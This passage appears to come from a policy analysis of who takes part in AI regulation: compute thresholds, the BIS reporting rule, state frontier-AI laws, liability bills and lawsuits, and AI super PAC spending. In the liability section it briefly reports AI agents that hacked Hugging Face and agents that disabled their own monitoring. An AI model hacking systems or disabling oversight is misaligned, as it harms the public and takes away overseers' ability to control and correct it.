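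Moving a compute threshold changes which companies have a reason to lobby over it. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has duties in Europe but little reason to lobby in California, unless it plans a larger training run. A model with the same number of parameters would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If California lowered that threshold to 3 × 10²⁵, the developer would immediately have a reason to take part. A company above both the European and Californian thresholds might want a higher threshold that exempts it or, as Stigler's theory suggests, a lower one that burdens its smaller rivals.

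As Ball observed, a fixed compute threshold also covers more firms over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations so far, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of the companies that will train those models had little reason to join the debate when officials chose the threshold.

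### The 2023 order and the fight over presidential power

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations into American policy. It required the Commerce Department to make companies report on powerful models they were developing, and set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order doesn't explain either figure, and the White House wrote it without a formal public comment period, so no docket shows who suggested them.

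Biden's AI order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Conservatives attacked this use of the law within months. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said there was no national emergency on AI, and industry advocates also opposed the reporting duty, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, also objected to the use of the act.

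A House subcommittee took up the dispute in March 2024, at a hearing transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired it, called the use of the act apparent overreach and "quite frankly, illegal". She cited a letter from 20 state attorneys general, who argued that the act allows the government to promote production but not to regulate a new technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the same argument in his testimony. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, praised the order for balancing innovation with equity.

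Neither Mace nor Connolly mentioned the 10²⁶ threshold in their opening statements. They disagreed about how far a president may go in regulating private companies, a question that can be debated without knowing what a training run is. But Mace also warned that the reports could give foreign spies a list of targets, an argument that companies would soon make themselves.

This looks like the pattern in accounting, where politicians join debates about the role of government for ideological reasons. But party loyalty would explain it equally well, because Republicans were attacking a Democratic president's order in an election year.

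### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

Six months after the hearing, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed a detailed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule kept the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The rule proposed in the Federal Register (2024) would have required companies to tell BIS every quarter about any training run planned for the next six months that would exceed the compute threshold. BIS would then have sent questions about the run, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

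The proposal also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which brought in firms that own large data centres but might not train models themselves. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Before the public comment period, BIS had already raised the minimum network speed for these clusters from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300, without giving a reason.

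BIS expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms. With so few companies affected, Olson's theory would predict that industry would organise a response and almost no one else would respond.

At least eight organisations commented in the 30 days that BIS allowed. They were three business associations, a technology policy think tank, three nonprofits concerned with AI's risks, and Hugging Face (2024). All eight published or announced their comments themselves, so this list doesn't show how many individuals or other companies wrote to BIS. Tran and colleagues may not have covered this docket, since they included only dockets that had led to a government response.

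### What the commenters wanted

The three business associations accepted the reporting duty in principle but tried to lighten it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual instead of quarterly reports. Two technology trade groups, CCIA (*Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2024) and SIIA (*Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, 2024), would have accepted reports twice a year. None of the three asked BIS to change the 10²⁶ threshold.

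All three associations used the same calculation. BIS had estimated that the rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, and the associations divided this by 15 companies to get about 333 hours each, which they said was too low. The Chamber described 333 hours as the maximum per company under BIS's estimate, but it is the minimum. If only five companies had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

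| Objection | Who made it | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is a poor measure of risk | Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) | Thresholds based on performance |
| Companies count compute in different ways | CCIA; SIIA | Counting principles written by leading developers |
| Reports are too frequent and take too long | U.S. Chamber of Commerce; CCIA; SIIA | Reports once or twice a year |
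| Sensitive information could leak | The same three, and Mace | Secure storage and, for the associations, protection from public records requests |
| Open-source projects may have no clear owner | Center for Data Innovation | Adjusted duties for open models |
| The president lacks the authority | Mace, Thierer and 20 attorneys general | A decision by Congress |

The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank in this group, made the most fundamental technical objection: a model trained with little compute can be more dangerous than one trained with a lot, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as the technology changes. It cited a paper by Sara Hooker on the limits of compute thresholds, published by the AI developer Cohere. The objection is sound, but a performance threshold would need agreed tests of dangerous abilities, and SIIA pointed out in its own comment that the science behind such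 tests was at an early stage.

Supporters of the rule also acknowledged that better training methods weaken a fixed threshold. If a new method achieves the same abilities with a third of the compute, a model that once needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations needs only 4 × 10²⁵ and drops below the American threshold without becoming any safer. Chaudhry (2024) noted this trend in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI's risks. But he wanted more oversight in response, including a registry of large collections of chips. He also warned that buyers can resell chips until nobody can trace them, so the government should not rely on what companies choose to report.

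The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported compute as an interim threshold that BIS would revise, and described the cost of compliance as minimal compared with that of training a large model. The group also urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have answered the conservatives' legal objection. A third nonprofit, IAPS, used its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* to ask for a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could report to BIS.

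### Who decides how to count?

The outcome of the dispute over counting can determine whether a model is covered. A developer might use 9 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training and another 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good answers. The total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither stage does if they count as separate runs. BIS's definition of training covered both stages, but the reporting duty applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold, and the proposal did not specify whether two stages make one run. CCIA complained that the term was unclear and wanted a list of activities that companies would not have to report.

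CCIA and SIIA also urged BIS to draw on the principles for counting compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. SIIA wanted BIS to use them in deciding which models the rule would cover. Firms subject to the rule would then have helped decide when it applied to them. Yew and Judge describe something similar, where a company offers officials a ready-made technical definition. BIS still had good reason to consider the principles, because developers know best how they record their own computing.

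SIIA knew more about the planned questions than the proposal disclosed. BIS had sent AI companies a mandatory survey in January 2024, and SIIA commented on the survey's benchmarks and its treatment of pauses in development. SIIA also wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators usually cannot judge whether a model is suitable for release. The proposal listed only broad topics, so other commenters had much less to respond to. This fits Ramanna's theory of thin political markets, which would predict that useful knowledge comes mainly from the regulated firms.

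The comments never had a chance to change a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and an online tracker lists no final version of the proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This outcome gave the politicians who objected to federal power what they wanted. It also made the companies' requests for fewer reports irrelevant, so we can't tell how much of what they asked for BIS would have granted.

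### Europe's lower line

The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has capabilities that may pose a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't belong in that category.

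Negotiators for the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission agreed on the threshold in closed talks in December 2023. Such talks leave no public minutes, so the official record doesn't show who proposed 10²⁵ or who resisted it. The Commission can change the number later.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deal with smaller cases. They treat 10²³ operations as one sign that a model is general-purpose, and they also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the first table, that means more than 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Most businesses that adapt a large model for their own purposes will use far less, so they have little reason to argue about the threshold.

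### The state laws

California kept the federal threshold after the federal order was revoked. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law enacted that September, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications counts toward the total, so the developer in the earlier example could not avoid the law by dividing its training into stages. Compute used to answer questions after the model's release doesn't count, even though a model can often give better answers with more time.

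SB 53 covers developers based on training compute but doesn't require them to report it. Every developer of a frontier model must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents. Developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, while the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, lobbied against it. The enacted text does not show who asked for the revenue test.

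New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that the act also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) if the computing cost more than $5 million. That provision addressed an obvious way around a compute threshold. The original law exempted universities engaged in academic research.

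Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version follows California's definition of a covered model, which contains no separate test for distillation. It also replaces the spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

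Replacing the spending test with a revenue test changed which companies bear the law's burden. A startup with $50 million in revenue that spends $150 million on computing to train a model above 10²⁶ operations would have been a large developer under the original law, but is not under the amended one. The revenue test does cover a company with $600 million in revenue that trains such a model for $60 million, which the original spending test would have left out.

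Both companies therefore had reason to join the talks, on opposite sides. But the governor and legislators negotiated the changes without a public docket like the one for the federal proposal. The lower fines benefit every large developer, which is consistent with industry pressure but doesn't prove it.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled largely on the other two laws, but adding annual independent audits for large frontier developers. The law uses the same $500 million revenue test. The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to NBC News figures cited by AnIntent (2026).

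### Low salience or the wrong kind of attention?

The Illinois vote suggests that a compute threshold doesn't divide the parties by itself. Biden's order used the same threshold, and Republicans in Congress attacked that order. In Illinois the legislature adopted the threshold, so the objection that a president was stretching a defence law didn't apply. The comparison is loose, because the legislators were different and the two measures imposed different duties. But the Hugging Face break-in can't explain the agreement between the parties in Illinois, because it happened in July 2026 and both chambers had voted in May.

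Compute reporting partly fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics. Politicians showed little interest in the threshold, and the argument over how to count compute was mostly among specialists. When partisans took an interest, they focused on the president's authority and the burden on private business. Companies did not clearly win the quiet part of the debate, since three states now apply the 10²⁶ threshold to them.

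The theory of thin political markets explains the participation of the three nonprofits less well. They do not sell AI models, but they understood the subject well enough to propose changes to test reports and chip records. Donors can evidently pay for expertise outside the industry, at least on subjects they consider important. None of the eight known commenters is a consumer group or union, although eight is too few to show that such groups stayed away.

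The compute threshold is the most important choice in these rules, and it has the thinnest public record. The White House picked 10²⁶ operations without a docket, and California, New York and Illinois repeated the figure. California's law at least requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions. The department must take into account input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

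## Who fights over liability for harm caused by AI?

Parents, trial lawyers and state attorneys general have all joined the fight over liability, though they hardly appear in the record on compute thresholds or technical standards. A legislator can decide who should pay when AI harms a child without knowing how to count training operations. AI companies lobby on liability too, because it could cost them a great deal of money.

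### One injury under three rules

Suppose a doctor uses an AI agent to prepare prescriptions. The agent enters ten times the right dose, the doctor misses the mistake, and the patient suffers an injury that costs $500,000.

Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes apply a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a developer is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If an automatic dose check costs $2 million and would prevent ten such injuries, it saves $5 million, so a developer that leaves it out is careless. If it would prevent only three, it saves $1.5 million, which is less than the check costs, so the developer owes nothing for leaving it out.

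Under strict liability, a developer can be liable even if it was careful. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, as The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains.

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, a bill from the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from liability for errors that occur while a licensed professional is serving a client. To qualify for this safe harbour, a developer must first publish a description of the model and its instructions, and tell professionals about the model's known limits. A developer that was reckless would get no protection.

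| Rule | What the patient must prove against the developer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, damage and a causal link | The developer if it was careless |
| Strict liability | A defect, damage and a causal link | The developer |
| RISE Act safe harbour | Recklessness, or a condition the developer failed to meet | Not the developer, if it met the conditions |

A doctor who was careless may also have to pay under any of these rules. If neither the doctor nor the developer is liable, the patient bears the loss.

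The RISE Act also gives developers 30 days to update their documents after they discover a serious new fault. If the developer learns of the dosing error on 1 March, it has until 31 March, and a patient injured during that time has a claim against it only if it was reckless. After that, an injured patient also has a claim if the developer has still published no warning and a warning would have prevented the injury.

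### The technical questions that remain

Liability is more plainly about consequences than model testing or compute reporting are, because a liability rule determines who pays. But a court must still answer some technical questions before applying it.

Causation is difficult to prove. If an AI agent prescribes the wrong dose, the error might come from the model, the software that connects it to the pharmacy or an ambiguous instruction, and the agent may not repeat the error when an expert runs it again. The standard of care is also difficult to establish, because a court needs to know what other careful developers do. Proving a defect is difficult too, because an agent that makes one dangerous error in 100,000 prescriptions may be safer than a doctor who makes three but less safe than a competing agent.

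Technical committees influence liability even when they never discuss it. If a standard recommends a dose check, a patient's lawyer can cite the standard as evidence that a careful developer would have included one.

### Europe keeps one directive and drops another

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove. According to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), it formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during a wider rethink of overregulation that followed the American turn toward deregulation. Its official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, objected to the withdrawal, so not all supporters of stricter liability were on the left.

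The revised Product Liability Directive survived and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud services, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an injured patient could sue under it but a hospital could not.

The directive keeps strict liability but makes it easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. As Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains, the court presumes a defect if the developer doesn't comply, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The developer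 can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumptions raise a claimant's chance of success (p) and lower the cost (C) in the inequality pB + V > C. They also give the standards committee JTC 21 some influence over lawsuits, because a developer that follows a harmonised standard can more easily show it met the AI Act's requirements.

National governments are still working out the details of implementing the revised EU Product Liability Directive. Only Hungary had adopted its implementing law by June 2026, and drafts from other countries differed on matters such as the burden of proof, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft as of 4 December.

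### California's vetoed bill

The best-known American fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue those that didn't.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, warning that it would damage innovation. After it was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a rival developer, supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Democrats were divided. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it focused on the size of models rather than the risks of how people use them. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes SB 53, the state's later transparency law, as a pared-down version of the bill by the same author.

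### Congress

Federal proposals go in both directions, and several have sponsors from both parties.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (June 2025) | Lummis (Republican) | Protects developers from some claims over professional use |
| AI LEAD Act (September 2025) | Durbin (Democrat), Hawley (Republican) and three others | Lets victims and attorneys general sue under federal product liability law |
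| Trump America AI Act (draft, March 2026) | Blackburn (Republican) | Allows negligence, strict liability and warranty claims |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Hawley (Republican), Murphy (Democrat) | Makes developers liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions against hacking by agents |

Senator Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Dick Durbin of Illinois want victims to be able to sue AI companies. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car, for which parents can sue the manufacturer, and Durbin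 says the threat of lawsuits will force companies to design for safety.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that Hawley's proposals would set back American AI and the economy. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says it may be unfair that the AI LEAD Act would apply to harm that occurred before it became law. The Senate sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and it has not moved since, according to BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025).

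The newest bill responds to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and lacked reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Judges would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable.

Both sides could gain from a compromise. In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A company might accept more federal liability to avoid fifty sets of state rules.

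### A liability shield in Illinois

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced Illinois SB 3444. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published a safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Such a developer could still have been sued if its carelessness caused a smaller disaster.

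*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, April 2026) describes a dispute over an Illinois bill on liability for harm caused by AI. OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a rival bill, SB 3261. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set a very low standard for developers, because a developer's state of mind usually doesn't matter when an activity is highly dangerous.

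By May, OpenAI had told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had only stayed silent about it. The bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in endorsing SB 315, which succeeded SB 3261 and is now the state's audit law.

This sequence fits Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, since OpenAI retreated after a public outcry. But experts had told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass anyway, and the industry was never united behind it because Anthropic was opposed. OpenAI may therefore have given up on a bill it did not expect to pass.

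### Adam's Law

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. His father testified to Congress, and on 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. The law requires chatbot companies to take reasonable measures against harmful conversations with children, and lets families sue if a violation causes actual harm.

The bill passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate. The Senate has 40 members, so nearly every Republican there voted for it. About a dozen of the Assembly's 80 members did not vote, and some of them may have quietly opposed it.

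Companies negotiated over the bill's text throughout. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's vice president of global policy worked with the bill's authors, and that OpenAI said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Anthropic avoided the law's duties because it does not allow users under 18. Forlini's source would not say which points were most contentious, so it is hard to tell what else the companies won.

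California's law limits which harms can lead to a lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (2026). A financial loss must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". The law doesn't define that term, so courts will have to decide what it means, probably with the help of expert witnesses.

### Lawyers, insurers and other newcomers

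Families who win under Adam's Law can also recover their lawyers' fees, which makes it much easier for them to sue. Suppose a family has suffered $100,000 in harm, a case costs $80,000 in legal fees and the chance of winning is 60%. If each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in the United States, the family recovers $60,000 on average, a net loss of $20,000. If the company must also pay the family's fees if the family wins, the average recovery rises to $108,000, a net gain of $28,000.

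Lawyers also gain from liability, because it makes more cases worth taking. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, endorsed the AI LEAD Act, as did the Social Media Victims Law Center. Both have a commercial interest in liability, as developers do, though their support may also be sincere. The bill's other endorsers included parents' groups and Bria AI, an AI company that said clear rules would help the public trust the technology.

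Insurers are harder to find in these disputes, and none is on the Senate committee's list of endorsers, though insurance associations fought Colorado's 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI. Insurers could still influence developers by refusing cover or demanding particular tests. According to a lawsuit described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic said in a November securities filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Such a shortfall would also limit what liability can achieve, because a developer can't pay more than its assets and insurance allow.

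Writers have mostly gone to court over copyright. Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'* reports that a group including the journalist John Carreyrou is suing six companies. The writers chose individual claims over a class action because an earlier settlement with Anthropic was expected to pay about $3,000 per book, or 2% of the legal maximum. Apart from SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047, unions have been much less visible in the liability fights.

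State attorneys general have been the most active newcomers. In August 2025, more than 40 of them, from both parties, wrote to 12 AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, later said of making ChatGPT safer, "We leave it to them for the how," and added that his office was interested in the outcome (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025).

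### Setting standards through the courts

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta calls the July break-in at Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

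He is suing for public nuisance, meaning a harm or danger to the community at large, and under the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure places to test models. If he wins, a judge rather than a standards committee will have set a testing standard for one developer.

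Bonta also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. He has mentioned 80 known incidents, which would come to $200,000 if each counted as one violation. If the court instead counted each user OpenAI had misled, a million such users would bring the penalties to $2.5 billion.

OpenAI replied that it takes misaligned models seriously and that the California attorney general's suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

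Four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance by building systems they can't control. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best current models.

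The nonprofits rely on the same Unfair Competition Law, but private parties can sue under it only if they have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* mentions the nonprofits' claim that they had to divert resources from other work, which they probably make to meet this requirement. The nonprofits also cite a 2025 California law that prevents developers from avoiding responsibility by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

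Much of their evidence comes from the companies themselves. The complaint quotes warnings about catastrophe from Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, while Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring. Companies may become less candid if plaintiffs keep using their disclosures against them. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that outside evaluators would otherwise see only with its permission.

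Both cases are weeks old, with no reported ruling. An earlier case is slightly further along. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also under pressure over the break-in.

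Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge who granted the order would need a way to measure alignment, which evaluators still lack.

### Does ideology predict who takes part?

Visible harm brought politicians into the debate, as the accounting study would predict, but their positions don't divide neatly into left and right. Hawley and Blackburn want to expand developers' liability while Lummis wants to limit it, though all three are conservative Republicans. A Democrat sponsored the Illinois liability shield, and attorneys general from both parties are suing the same company.

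This is hard to explain with a single ideological scale. In Poole and Rosenthal's model, if a liberal at −0.4 and a conservative at 0.5 both prefer a bill to existing law, a moderate at 0.1 should prefer it too. If liberals and conservatives supported a bill that moderates opposed, that would suggest something else matters, such as distrust of large technology companies. But the AI LEAD Act has only five sponsors, and moderates who have not sponsored it might still vote for it.

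Conservative ideology can also support either side of the liability debate. It favours holding people responsible for the damage they cause, and lawsuits don't require a new regulatory agency. Hawley appealed to personal responsibility in September and rejected letting AI companies write their own regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. But conservatives tend to worry about lawsuits that burden business, and many of Hawley's Republican colleagues put competition with China first. Two senators with equally strong principles and similar voting scores could therefore disagree about AI liability.

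The near-unanimous votes for Adam's Law also contrast with the party divisions over earlier state consumer protection bills. They are more like the House vote on intimate deepfakes, where the victims were just as visible.

Companies kept lobbying after the consequences became plain. Five large companies helped negotiate Adam's Law, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed competing bills in Illinois. A liability rule can cost a developer far more than a reporting duty, so how much money is at stake may matter more to companies than whether the debate is technical. This is closer to the stock options case than to the idea that ideology replaces money.

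To separate ideology from lobbying, a researcher would need every sponsor's voting record and the donations each received from developers and trial lawyers. Trial lawyers give mostly to Democrats, so a Democrat's support for a liability bill is hard to interpret. Republican sponsors such as Hawley are more informative, because neither their party's usual position on lawsuits nor its usual donors would predict their support.

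## When does the pattern fail in a fast-moving field with few established firms?

The accounting finding depends on several conditions that held fairly well for banks and for companies that paid staff in stock options, but all of them are doubtful for AI. Firms in each industry mostly wanted the same rule. Both parties had long-held views on how far government should intervene in markets, and a left-right scale captured those views reasonably well. Companies could also work out most of a rule's effect on them from their own books.

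### Developers on opposite sides

People in the AI industry have paid for two opposing campaigns, although Olson's reasoning implies that a handful of leading developers should find it easy to pay for a joint one.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants a single federal framework for AI. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A few months later two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, created the Public First network to back candidates who want to regulate AI. Meta set up a third group, partly to resist state regulation, as Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025).

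Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit in the rival network, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) states that neither donation can be used to influence an election. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because a donation that pays for a group's public education work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own.

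The two networks' policies are closer than their spending suggests. Both want some safeguards, including online protections for children, and both support New York's RAISE Act in its final, weaker form. Their main dispute is over whether federal law should preempt state laws. Even there, Carson told CNBC that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably do so, and Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto denied opposing state laws as such (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, CNBC, 2026).

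The contest is not simply OpenAI against Anthropic. Brockman's donations are personal, OpenAI employees objected to them, and the two companies endorsed the same audit law in Illinois. Carson says Public First has received money from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the nonprofit doesn't publish its donors' names.

The split may have brought more money into politics than a united industry would have spent. In Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026), Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argues that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state laws. If he is right, each side's participation is partly a reaction to the other's, and a researcher who added the two sides' spending together would mistake a dispute within the industry for a powerful lobby.

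### What the campaign money bought

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who ran for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Counts of spending in his favour range from about $13 million to $19 million, depending on which groups they include.

Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Lasher was already the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him, so it is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result. Even if it did defeat Bores, Lasher promised after winning to pursue much the same regulation.

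Rogelberg concluded that month that AI companies had got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections. He relied heavily on Kovacevich, who thought it was too early to call any strategy a success or a failure. Kovacevich also suggested that the groups were partly trying to send a message to other politicians. If a legislator dropped an AI bill after seeing $8 million spent against a colleague, that would be a success for Leading the Future, but it wouldn't appear in election results.

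The final figures, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, are these:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate mostly reflects its choice of races. Sledge found that, by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The network's riskier bets mostly failed, according to a WIRED report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In the largest of these, its Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

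Public First's record is also a poor guide to what money can do. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* notes that Public First did worse with its Republicans than with its Democrats. But its winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws. Because they already know the subject, a technical debate in Congress will take them much less effort than it takes most new members.

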